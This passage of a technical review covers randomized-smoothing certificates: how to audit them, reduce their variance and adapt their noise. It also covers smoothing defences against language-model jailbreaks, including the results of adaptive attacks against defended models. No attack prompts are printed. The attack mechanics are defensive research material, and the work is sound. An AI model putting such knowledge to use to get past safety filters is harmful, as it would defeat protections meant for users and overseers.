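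The theorem also requires that the base classifier's outputs do not depend on earlier queries. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and the other class after that. It could receive a certificate for the first class and then never return that class again.

Deterministic certificates have rounding problems too. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples just inside certified radii that rounding had made slightly too large. They found them for more than 50% of inputs to random linear classifiers and up to 15% of inputs to a neural network trained on handwritten digits. These rates count an attack as successful if the perturbation's length, computed with ordinary rounding, is within the certified radius. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on the length instead, the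 rates were lower but not zero.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is unreliable because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues found cases where even a margin of 0.1 was too small. They propose interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit through every step of the calculation, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up.

### Three ways to check a certificate

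An auditor who doubts a certificate could repeat the test with independent noise, make the operator commit to a seed in advance, or ask for a cryptographic proof that the operator did the calculation correctly.

An auditor can repeat the test with existing technology, given access to the model and a trusted source of noise. This can also take much less computation than the original certification. Suppose an operator claims a radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5, which implies a vote share of 90%, but the true radius is only two thirds of that. The true share is then about 80%. With 1,000 new copies, the auditor would expect about 900 votes if the claim were true but would get about 800, a gap of roughly ten standard deviations. The auditor would need to use the repaired noise, because a classifier built to exploit rounding would otherwise pass again.

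A seed commitment addresses a different kind of cheating, in which the operator tries many seeds and reports the most convenient result. If a defence makes a single noisy pass and labels a photograph "piano" 45% of the time, an operator who wants that label has a 95% chance of getting it within five seeds. CERTIFY is harder to cheat, but with α = 0.001, trying 1,000 seeds could still give up to a 63% chance of an overstated radius. To prevent this, the operator commits to a seed before seeing the input by publishing a string that fixes the seed without revealing it. The operator later discloses the seed so the auditor can recreate the noise.

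The operator could still choose a bad seed before committing, so it is safer if the customer also contributes randomness. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIME, which explains a prediction by sampling points around the input. The operator commits to one random number, the customer sends another with the query, and the system generates the sample points from their sum. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) also has the two parties generate randomness jointly. In a defence against adversarial examples, the customer may be the attacker, so the operator must keep its number secret until the system has answered. If the operator then discloses the number, it needs a new one for the next query.

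A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it, such as a model's weights or a seed. For fully connected neural networks and the standard version of LIME, the system by Yadav and colleagues took at most 1.5 minutes to generate a proof that the operator had sampled the points and computed the explanation correctly, and at most 0.12 seconds to verify it.

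Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, extended such proofs to robustness certificates for networks with up to 2.9 million parameters. Their system, PANDA, certifies robustness by calculating limits on each layer's output, so it needs no noise. For the largest network with the most common type of neuron, the certificate took less than half a second to compute, while the proof took 226 seconds to generate and about 10 seconds to check. These timings are for versions of the protocols that do not yet hide the weights, although Zhong and colleagues expect full privacy to add only a small constant factor. The proof covers a version of the calculation that uses rounded whole numbers, so it doesn't strictly guarantee the robustness of the original model.

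None of these systems proves a smoothing certificate, but parts of such a proof exist. *PAC to the Future* (2026) and *VDDP* (2025) describe proofs that a privacy system generated its noise from a seed by the agreed procedure. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how to prove a secret model's benchmark score and check that the same weights produced a later answer. Repeating the test cannot show whether the live service uses the model that the auditor examined, but this check would help.

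The main obstacle is the number of passes. If proving one pass took a second, proving 100,000 would take 28 hours. Spot checks could take far less time. To raise a vote share from 80% to 90%, an operator has to falsify a tenth of the votes. If the operator had committed to every vote, an auditor who demanded proofs for 50 randomly chosen votes would have a 99.5% chance of catching the fraud. None of these papers tests such spot checks for smoothing.

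### Correct certificates and secure models

Cullen and colleagues argue that a correct certificate can still mislead people about security, because an adversarial example can receive one too. They fear that the word "guarantee" will encourage operators to neglect other precautions, turning certification into "security theater".

They argue in part that the certificate does not cover some attacks that leave an image looking almost unchanged. Rotating an image slightly can produce a large ℓ2 distance, so the certificate may not apply. An attacker may also change every value in the image by a tiny amount. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers such a change only up to R/√d per value, where d is the number of values. For an ImageNet photograph and a radius of 0.64, this is 0.64/388, or less than half of one brightness level, so the certificate does not rule out an attack that changes every value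 by one level.

Certificates can even help an attacker, because someone who knows the certified radius can skip the region inside it and search only beyond it. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

The objection that partial protection is better than none is strongest for certified accuracy on a test set. If a system correctly certifies 64% of clean test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, an attacker limited to smaller changes cannot reduce its accuracy on that set below 64%, apart from the small chance of sampling error and provided that the deployed system does not abstain. This holds for every attack within the limit, including those not yet invented. The guarantee starts from the clean image, so it still holds even though a certificate for an altered image cannot reveal the alteration.

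Cullen and colleagues reply that users will misunderstand the limits and become complacent. That is plausible, but they don't measure how certificates affect operators' behaviour. Their technical argument is more convincing. It applies mainly to certificates for individual live inputs, where nobody knows the correct label or whether the image is clean. An operator can avoid much of the problem by publishing certified accuracy, along with the type and size of attack it covers, and keeping the radii of individual inputs private.

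## Reducing variance while keeping the guarantee

Two runs of a smoothed classifier can give different results because the base classifier's votes are nearly split or because the system counted too few of them. Training, ensembles and denoising can make the vote less even, while better sampling methods count the same votes with less computation. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so an operator can use all of these and keep the certificate.

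Retraining the base classifier can both reduce abstentions and increase the true radius. Suppose retraining raised the vote share on the borderline bagel photograph from 55% to 80%. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, PREDICT would then abstain less than 0.1% of the time instead of 99%, and at σ = 0.5 the true radius would grow from 0.06 to 0.42. Taking 10,000 copies without retraining would also stop the abstentions, but the radius would stay at 0.06.

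### Training for agreement under noise

The usual way to train a base classifier is to show it noisy images and penalise it for missing the correct label. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, added a second penalty for giving different outputs on different noisy copies of the same image. Write F(x + δ) for the class probabilities that the network assigns to one noisy copy, F̂(x) for their average over the noise, and y for the correct label. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is large when the network gives the target a low probability. The training loss is the average over the noise of

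CE(F(x + δ), y) + λ · CE(F(x + δ), F̂(x))

where λ sets the weight of the second penalty.

Suppose the correct class is "bagel", the only alternative is "piano", and the network gives "bagel" a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.3 on another. The average is 0.6, and the second penalty is about 0.93. It would be 0.67 if both probabilities were 0.6, and 0.33 if both were 0.9, so the penalty is lower when the predictions are confident as well as when they agree. But it would also be 0.33 if both were 0.1, so only the first penalty stops the network from agreeing on the wrong class.

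Two noisy copies per image were enough in practice. Training on CIFAR-10 took 8.7 hours instead of 4.6, while training on adversarial examples took 23.1 hours. Prediction takes as long as before. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% |
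| With consistency penalty, λ = 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% |
| With consistency penalty, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% |

The moderate penalty gives a very good trade-off here, lowering standard accuracy by about one point and raising certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 14 points. The gains were smaller on ImageNet at σ = 1.0, where certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 19% to 25% and standard accuracy fell from 44% to 41%.

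When λ is large, a classifier can be consistent without being accurate. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Jeong and Shin found that λ = 40 often produced a classifier that had the largest possible radius on every input but was no more accurate than random guessing.

Papers in this field often condense such results into the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. By that measure, λ = 20 was the best setting in the table, at 0.737 compared with 0.525 without the penalty. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, explain why the average misleads. With two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, a classifier that always returns the same class gets the maximum radius of 3.8 on half of the images, so it averages 1.9. A classifier that is right on every image with 90% of the votes averages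 only about 1.3.

They also found that the specialised training methods they tested, including the consistency penalty, raised the correct class's vote share on easy images and lowered it on hard ones. They set a record for the average radius on CIFAR-10 with a method that discards hard images during training. A lower share on hard images can make repeated runs agree more often. If there are two classes and the correct one drops from 45% of the votes to 20%, the runs differ less because they return the wrong class more consistently. The researchers recommend replacing the average radius with the whole distribution of vote shares, from which a reader could also work out how often repeated runs would differ.

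### Averaging several networks

In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) used an ensemble as the base classifier. The ensemble runs several networks on each noisy copy, averages their scores for each class, and votes for the class with the highest average. The networks share an architecture and training method and differ only in their random seeds.

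The benefit follows from a short calculation. Let the margin be a network's score for the top class minus its score for the runner-up. With two classes, the network votes for the top class whenever the margin is positive. As the noise changes, the margin varies around its mean with some variance v. Suppose the margins of any two networks have correlation ζ, and therefore covariance ζv. The average of k margins combines k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so its variance is

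(kv + k(k − 1)ζv) / k² = v · (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

Averaging ten networks with ζ = 0.5 reduces the variance to (1 + 0.5 × 9)/10 = 0.55 of its original value. Adding more networks cannot lower this ratio below ζ, because averaging cannot remove the variation that the networks share. Horváth and colleagues apply the formula separately to the effect of the noise and to differences between training runs, each with its own ζ.

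If the margin is normally distributed and its mean stays the same, a variance ratio of 0.55 increases the true certified radius by 35%, since 1/√0.55 ≈ 1.35. A vote share of 80% rises to about 87%, but one of 55% rises only to about 57%. If the mean margin is negative, the networks usually get the image wrong, and the ensemble gets it wrong even more often.

An ensemble is an inefficient way to make answers repeatable. On the photograph with a share of 55%, PREDICT would need about 45% fewer copies, but each copy would take ten passes, so the total computation would be 5.5 times as high. The better reason to use an ensemble is that it can increase the certified radius. In one example that began with a single network and 1,000 copies, Horváth and colleagues found that using 50 networks increased the expected certified radius by 191%, while taking 50 times as many copies increased it by 28%.

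The ensembles set records when they appeared, with average certified radii of 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. Horváth and colleagues report gains of 5% to 21% over the best single member, although one of their CIFAR-10 ensembles gained only 3%. Ensembling ten networks trained on noisy images at σ = 0.5 raised standard accuracy from 65.8% to 69.0% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.0% to 29.8%. For networks trained with the consistency penalty, ensembling ten raised standard accuracy from 63.2% to 65.0% and certified accuracy from 36.0% to 38.6%. These gains are smaller, as one would expect if training had already removed part of the variation. The accuracy figures are more informative than the average radius because they show improvement at both small and large radii.

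The system can avoid much of the extra computation by running its most accurate networks first and skipping the rest if those agree. The guarantee still holds because the ensemble with this rule is still a fixed base classifier. With ten networks, stopping when the first five agreed cut certification time by a factor of 1.6 without reducing the average radius. Stopping when the first two agreed cut it by a factor of 3.25 and kept 81% of the ensemble's gain.

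Limiting how quickly a single network's outputs change with its input can also reduce their variance, but too strict a limit reduces the network's performance. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) combines such a limit with Bernstein's inequality, a statistical bound that becomes tighter when the variance is low.

### Removing the noise before classifying

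An operator can put a denoiser in front of a classifier instead of training the classifier to handle noise. Salman and colleagues introduced this method, denoised smoothing, in 2020. The smoothing theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as one base classifier, so the certificate remains valid even if the denoiser works badly.

In 2022 another group including Carlini replaced the specially trained denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. The system finds the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, uses the model to estimate the noise in the image, and subtracts that estimate in a single step. Running the model through all its stages would be slower and let errors build up. The single step also adds no randomness, unlike DiffPure's many noisy steps.

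The estimate is never perfect. If ε is the noise that the system drew, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ε̃ is the model's estimate, the classifier receives

x + σ(ε − ε̃)

instead of the clean image x. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured the difference on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it grew with σ. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs therefore has to label images unlike any it has seen, and different draws of the noise alter the photograph in different ways, which splits the vote.

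Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images reduces this mismatch, but most random draws of noise are not very difficult for the classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues look for harder ones. They draw the noise, use the gradient to adjust it so that the classifier does worse on the denoised image, and train on the result. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they adjusted the noise once per image.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, certified at 1.0 | CIFAR-10, standard | ImageNet, certified at 3.0 | ImageNet, standard |
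|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 23.0% | 62.0% | 13% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 42.8% | 72.8% | 22% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned on difficult noise | 46.6% | 75.2% | 29% | 68% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. Training on difficult noise added another 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet, but either gain could be partly chance because the tests used so few images. At a radius of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the two fine-tuned versions tied at 69.6%, and the one trained on difficult noise had a standard accuracy nearly 4 points lower.

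Denoising thus improves both the radius and standard accuracy, at least at the larger radii. However, it adds computation for every copy, and the ImageNet denoiser has 552 million parameters, more than six times as many as the classifier it feeds.

### Stopping when the vote is clear

CERTIFY takes the same number of copies for an obvious bagel as for a doubtful one. Horváth and colleagues save most of that work with staged sampling. The operator chooses a target radius r in advance, and the system then works through up to four batches of new copies:

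1. It classifies 100 copies and calculates a lower and an upper bound on the top class's vote share.
2. If the lower bound is high enough to prove the radius r, it returns the class.
3. If the upper bound is too low for r, it abstains.
4. Otherwise it repeats the test with 1,000 copies, then 10,000, then 120,000, and abstains if the last batch does not settle the matter.

For σ = r = 0.25, the vote share has to be above Φ(1), or 84%. If all of the first 100 copies are classified as "bagel", the lower bound is already 92% and the system can stop. Each batch is another chance to make a mistake, so each gets only a quarter of the failure probability α. That makes the bounds slightly looser, which is why the last batch has 120,000 copies instead of the usual 100,000.

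With one network on CIFAR-10, 75% of images needed only the first batch and 3% needed all four. Images needed about 4,900 copies on average, a twentieth of the usual number, and the 3% used about four fifths of all the copies. An ensemble of ten networks that also stopped early when five agreed needed 55 times fewer copies and 67 times less time, with no loss of certified accuracy. At r = 0.75, which requires a share of 99.9%, the saving in copies was less than sixfold.

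An operator who checks the count after every copy and stops as soon as the result is clear cannot rely on an ordinary confidence bound, because each check adds to the risk of stopping on a misleading count. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, by Václav Voráček, solves this problem with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every step simultaneously with probability 1 − α. The operator can therefore stop at any step and keep the guarantee.

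One way to construct them is to check only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on copies, and allow the k-th check a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), which adds up to α over all checks. Another way uses an imaginary gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the vote share were 50%. If the share is 50%, the gambler's chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. So if the gambler does multiply it by 1,000, the system can rule out a share of 50% at α = 0.001.

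The gambler bases each bet on the votes so far. After H votes for "bagel" in t copies, the gambler stakes a fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on "bagel" and the rest on "piano". If every vote is for "bagel", the money has grown 1,270-fold after 13 copies and the system can stop. PREDICT would need at least 11 unanimous copies, so being able to stop at any time adds at most two copies here.

On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed 40% to 73% fewer copies than staged sampling to decide whether an image met a given radius. With a retrained network, the reduction was 17% to 47%. Voráček also points out that staged sampling must abstain on any input that its last batch leaves undecided, whereas sampling with a confidence sequence can continue.

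These methods leave the vote share, the true radius and the smoothed classifier's accuracy unchanged. They reduce inconsistency only if the operator uses the copies saved on clear images for images where the vote is close. *RRISE* describes other ways to save copies, such as setting the number separately for each input or reusing results across related classifiers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an approximate formula for how much the radius shrinks with fewer copies, which could help an operator choose how many to use.

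Replacing the votes with a prediction is much riskier because it removes the guarantee, even though repeated runs would return the same radius. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) describes networks that predict the certified radius directly. They overestimated it for 19% to 23% of test images, by about 30% on average.

### Getting more from the same votes

A tighter calculation can also raise the certified radius without any new copies. CERTIFY counts all votes against the top class as votes for one rival. It therefore abstains when "bagel" gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 20%, although the theorem gives a radius of about 0.18 at σ = 0.5. Voráček estimates the runner-up's share separately, dividing α between the two estimates. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, this method raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61. It also avoids some abstentions because it can certify inputs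 where no class has a majority.

Voráček's other improvement makes the certificate itself random. A vote over n copies has only n + 1 possible counts, so the Clopper–Pearson method has only n + 1 possible bounds. For most vote shares it therefore fails less often than α allows, and so gives a smaller radius than necessary. The randomised version draws a number W between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick a bound between the one for the actual count k and the one for k + 1. If X is the number of votes for the class in n copies, the bound is the smallest share p at which

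P(X > k) + W · P(X = k)

reaches α. With W = 1 this is the ordinary bound, and any lower W gives a higher one. Voráček proves that it fails with probability exactly α and that no valid interval is tighter.

The gain is largest when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all 100 copies agree, the bound is (α/W)^(1/100). At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the ordinary radius is 0.75. It rises to 0.78 if W = 0.5 and to 1.00 if W = 0.01. If W is 0.001 or less, the bound is 100% and the radius is infinite. That certificate is almost certainly false, but it appears only once in a thousand unanimous votes, which is the failure rate the operator accepted.

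This makes the results less consistent, because two runs with identical votes can now report different radii. An operator could also redraw W until the radius was large, so an auditor would need to know that the operator had committed to W in advance. The method is better suited to measuring certified accuracy on a large test set, where the extra randomness mostly averages out, than to certifying one user's photograph.

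### Choosing the noise for each input

A clear photograph can remain recognisable under heavy noise and so have a large certified radius, while a difficult one may be recognisable only under light noise. However, if the system chooses the noise level σ separately for each input, the usual formula does not give a valid certificate.

The proof compares the votes at the original image and at the attacked image under the same noise. If σ depends on the input, changing the image may also change σ. The system might certify "bagel" within a radius of 0.64 using σ = 0.5, then receive an image 0.3 away, switch to σ = 1.0 and answer "piano". *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that some published methods have this flaw.

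Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how much σ can vary before the guarantee disappears. For a CIFAR-10 image with a vote share of 99.9%, σ at the attacked image must be at least 95.3% of σ at the original. Below that, no radius can be certified from the vote shares. For ImageNet, the minimum is 99.4%.

The limits are so strict because images contain so many numbers. Gaussian noise on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 24.9 at σ = 0.45, and rarely differs from these lengths by more than 1. The two clouds of noisy copies therefore hardly overlap, even if they have the same centre. A base classifier could label almost all of one cloud "bagel" and almost all of the other "piano". Súkeník and colleagues built a system that changes σ slowly enough to keep a valid certificate.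 It eased some of the problems of constant noise, but they say the design still needs improvement.

Dual Randomized Smoothing, the two-model system by Sun and colleagues, avoids this limit by certifying the choice of σ as well as the class. On CIFAR-10, the first model chooses σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and its certificate gives a radius within which that choice cannot change. The second model's certificate gives the usual radius for the class. Both guarantees hold within the smaller radius, so if the choice of σ is certified within 0.40 and the class within 0.64, the final radius is 0.40. Each stage gets half of α.

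The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies. Multiscale is an earlier system that tries several noise levels and uses the largest one that yields a certificate.

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Constant σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
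| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise the dual system's relative gains over Multiscale, which are 16% at radius 0.5 and 20% at 0.75. But constant noise of σ = 0.5 beats the dual system at every radius in the table except 2.0, even though only the dual system had a fine-tuned classifier. The dual system's strength is that it does reasonably well at both 0.5 and 2.0, which no single constant σ does. An operator who cares about one particular radius should still choose a constant σ to suit it. Multiscale is still better than the dual system on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, and on ImageNet at radius 2.0, where its certified accuracy was 8 percentage points higher.

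The second vote adds another source of variation between runs. Even if the classifier clearly labels a photograph a bagel at every noise level, the photograph may lie on the border between two choices of σ. PREDICT can then abstain on the choice of σ in one run and not in the next.

For sequences such as text or code, *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the share of elements it randomly deletes rather than the amount of Gaussian noise. Its certificate requires no assumption about how the deletion rate depends on the input, but it is more complicated to calculate.

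### Inputs near the boundary

Somewhere between a photograph of a bagel and a photograph of a piano, the smoothed classifier's answer has to change. At that boundary the vote is tied, and close to it the vote is nearly tied, whichever base classifier the operator uses. The smoothing theorem makes this precise. An input at a distance u from the boundary cannot have a certified radius larger than u, because another class wins on the far side. With two classes and constant noise, its vote share therefore cannot be above

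Φ(u/σ)

Better training and denoising cannot raise this limit. It implies that PREDICT cannot answer reliably within a minimum distance of the boundary, whatever the base classifier. The table gives that distance at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, where "reliably" means on 99% of runs.

| Noisy copies | Vote share needed | Minimum distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 59% | 0.11 |
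| 10,000 | 53% | 0.04 |

A better base classifier can move the boundary away from real photographs so fewer of them fall inside this band, but an attacker can still push a photograph back into it. A smaller σ narrows the band but also lowers the largest radius the system can certify.

Near the boundary, a system has to abstain, take more copies or give an answer that may change on the next run. With the betting method, it needs about 2,100 copies on average to settle a vote share of 55%, and about 7 million for one of 50.1%. At an exact tie, it has a 99.9% probability of never stopping. Every real system therefore needs a maximum number of copies, and its operator has to decide whether an input that reaches the maximum gets no answer or an unstable one. Exact enumeration of the noise avoids that choice, but two almost identical images on opposite sides of the boundary will still always get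 different answers.

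## Randomised defences for text and numerical outputs

The voting methods described so far count identical labels. Written answers rarely match word for word, even when they agree in substance, and averages of noisy numbers rarely match exactly. A defence for these outputs therefore needs a rule for when two answers count as the same.

Voting on text outputs requires grouping different texts into the same class. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10^94 possible 20-token answers, so hardly any exact answer would receive two votes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* proposes sorting the answers with a second language model, which can label each answer harmful or harmless, match it to a short list of robot commands such as "gripper-open", or group answers that mean the same thing.

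### A stable verdict with varying text

Most smoothing defences for language models target jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The best-known defence comes from Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*. It works in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a few per cent of the characters in each.
2. Run the language model on every copy.
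3. Have a judge, which may be a keyword search or another model, mark each answer as safe or unsafe.
4. Take a majority vote, then return one of the answers that agree with it, chosen at random.

The method works against attacks that append an automatically optimised string, because the string usually stops working when a few of its characters change. With more than six copies, the success rate of one such attack fell from 98% on one model and 51% on another to below 1% on both.

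The verdict can be very consistent. If each copy has an 80% chance of getting a safe answer and a tie counts as safe, ten copies give a safe verdict 99.4% of the time. Two runs then reach different verdicts only about 1.3% of the time.

But the vote only decides whether the responses are safe, and the returned text is the answer to a single altered copy. Suppose the altered copies of a harmless question get "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. All the answers are safe, so the vote always has the same result, but two runs contradict each other 42% of the time. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also describes returning a random one of the responses that agree with the vote.

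A language model's answers vary even without a defence, because the model usually chooses each token at random. If it picks its likeliest token 99% of the time at every step, two answers of 200 tokens will be identical only about 2% of the time. An operator can make the model always pick the likeliest token, which leaves only the rounding effects that can alter any classifier's output. To measure how much variation a defence adds, a tester has to run the same prompts repeatedly on the undefended model with the same sampling settings.

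### Extra calls and worse answers

SmoothLLM needs N model calls for every prompt, and altered prompts are harder to understand. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Changing more characters often led models to reply that the prompt was a series of unrelated words, and several judges count that reply as a successful jailbreak.

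Newer defences try to preserve the prompt's meaning. Semantic smoothing does this with transformations such as paraphrasing. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, first damage each copy of the prompt and then repair it by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or translating. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B against an attack that rewords harmful requests in plausible language. The attack's designers could adapt it to each defence.

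| Defence | Instructions followed correctly | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 32% |
| SmoothLLM | 31.3% | 28% |
| Semantic smoothing | 56.2% | 16% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 58.0% | 12% |

Repairing the copies clearly helps, although Lin and colleagues tested only small or outdated models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

Their system also returns more consistent text. If the model complies with most of the copies, the system returns the model's answer to the original prompt. Otherwise, it returns one of the refusals at random. The random changes can therefore affect whether the system refuses and how the refusal is worded, but not the content of an accepted answer.

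Robey and colleagues had already tried answering the original prompt, which restored instruction-following accuracy to the undefended level. But the rule printed in their paper answers the original prompt when the answers to the altered copies look safe, so an attack that works only on the original would get through. They report similar robustness anyway, so their experiments may have used a different rule.

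Disrupt-and-rectify took 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies, compared with 0.7 for a single call. With two copies, it took 1.6 seconds and stopped a string-based attack on Llama 2 almost as well. The attack's success rate was at most 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for ten copies. But the system refuses a prompt when the vote is tied, so with two copies a single refusal is enough. If each copy of a harmless prompt has a 5% chance of being refused, the system with two copies refuses the prompt about 10% of the time, and two runs give different verdicts about 18% of the time. With ten copies, both figures are close to zero.

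The "guaranteed" in the title depends on a theorem that assumes a single altered copy of an attack already gets a refusal often enough. Under that assumption, the vote succeeds with high probability. For a vote over ten copies to succeed 99% of the time, the theorem requires a refusal probability of 98% per copy. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but an exact calculation gives about 78%. With either figure, the guarantee doesn't cover an attack that survives most alterations. If a single copy gets a refusal only 30% of the time, voting over ten lowers the refusal rate to 15%.

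### Strong attacks on language-model defences

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked each defended system as a whole, with full knowledge of how it worked. They tested three models on 50 harmful requests, and the attacker could append 20 tokens to each.

| Defence | Requests still refused |
|---|---|
| Four deterministic defences | 0–2% |
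| Random replacement of tokens | 82–86% |
| Random masking of tokens | 80–88% |
| SmoothLLM | 62–68% |

When the same attack targeted only the undefended model, the four deterministic defences still refused 70–100% of the requests. They offer some protection against an attacker who doesn't know about them, but almost none against one who does.

Chen and colleagues think randomness obstructs the search for an attack, as it did with many image defences, and that better attacks would lower the measured robustness. They argue this because 20 added tokens are enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a safety detector. Their argument is plausible but not conclusive, because added tokens that change the meaning of a request may also make the model's answer harmless. They did not find a stronger attack that broke the randomised defences, so the defences' true robustness remains unknown.

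They therefore also computed certified lower bounds, for a detector that labels prompts as harmful or safe. With random masking, each token is hidden with probability β. If an attacker changes d tokens, the original and changed prompts look identical only when the mask hides all d of them, which has probability β^d. So if the detector flags the original prompt with probability p_A, it flags the changed one with probability at least

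p_A − (1 − β^d)

For β = 0.1 and p_A = 1, this is 10% for one changed token and 0.01% for four.

To get useful certificates from such small numbers, Chen and colleagues treat a prompt as harmful if its probability of being flagged is above 0.0046%. With random replacement instead of masking, a detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens against changes anywhere in the prompt. A detector built on Llama-3-8B averaged 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a padded region after a fixed opening. By their own annotations, the average limit is 2.12 changes before a short request can lose its harmful meaning, so the GPT-4o result is close to the best one could hope for.

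The low threshold makes these guarantees hard to use. Raising it to 10% reduced the average radius to zero in six of the configurations that allow changes anywhere, which is consistent with the formula for masking. At the original threshold, a prompt that only just meets it would need about 100,000 copies for a 99% chance of being flagged at least once. With 100 copies, the chance is below 0.5%. The idealised detector's result is certain, but a live service could rarely run enough copies to reproduce it.

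An operator also has to decide which text to randomise. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps the developer's instructions and the chat format fixed so that the application still works, and randomly removes parts of the user's query. This assumes that the attack is in the query. For an agent that also reads web pages and files, the operator would have to randomise those too.

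### Images combined with text

When a model takes an image and text, an attacker can change both at once. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a safety filter for memes whose picture and text are each harmless alone but unsafe together. They prove that separate certificates for the image and the text cannot simply be combined, because an attack can stay within both certified limits and still change the joint verdict.

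Their joint certificate loses little robustness when the attacker can only append text. On the 100 memes where at least one method gave a useful certificate, the average image radius was 3.76 with one appended token, compared with 3.99 for an image-only certificate. The average text limit was 3.07 tokens instead of 3.26. When the attacker could change any token, the text limit fell to 0.33.

These results use the same 0.0046% threshold. In a test on 20 examples, attacks within the certified limits raised the share of noisy copies judged safe to about 74%. A filter using an ordinary majority vote would probably have passed many of these inputs, though this does not violate the certificate. Certification with 10,000 copies took about 500 seconds per input on one H100 graphics processor. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes.

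Smoothing only the image is faster because the model can process many noisy images in parallel. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, and 1,000 took 38 seconds. However, the certificate does not cover changes to the text.

The same paper shows how to allow for a judge that makes mistakes. If the judge mislabels a share ε of answers in each direction and assigns a share q to the winning class, the true share is

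p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

For q = 80% and ε = 5%, p is about 83%. Ignoring the errors is therefore safe when the winning class has a majority, but only if both kinds of error are equally common, as the formula assumes. A judge might instead label one in five harmful answers as harmless and never make the opposite error. If only 45% of the answers are harmless, the judge will label 56% as harmless, and the majority vote will be wrong.

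### Averages and medians of numbers

For a model f that predicts a number, smoothing usually replaces the vote with a mean:

g(x) = E[f(x + noise)]

A real system averages a finite sample, so two runs almost always differ slightly. Suppose an age estimator's predictions for noisy copies of a photograph follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six years. Two averages over 20 copies will differ by more than one year about 60% of the time, but by more than six years less than 0.2% of the time. Whether this system counts as consistent therefore depends on how large a difference is tolerated.

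The median, the middle prediction, has a guarantee that follows from the smoothing theorem. For any age, "at most this old" is a yes-or-no question, and an attack of length ‖δ‖ can change the share of "yes" votes only by the amount derived for two classes. The median after the attack must therefore lie between these two percentiles of the original predictions:

Φ(−‖δ‖/σ) and Φ(‖δ‖/σ)

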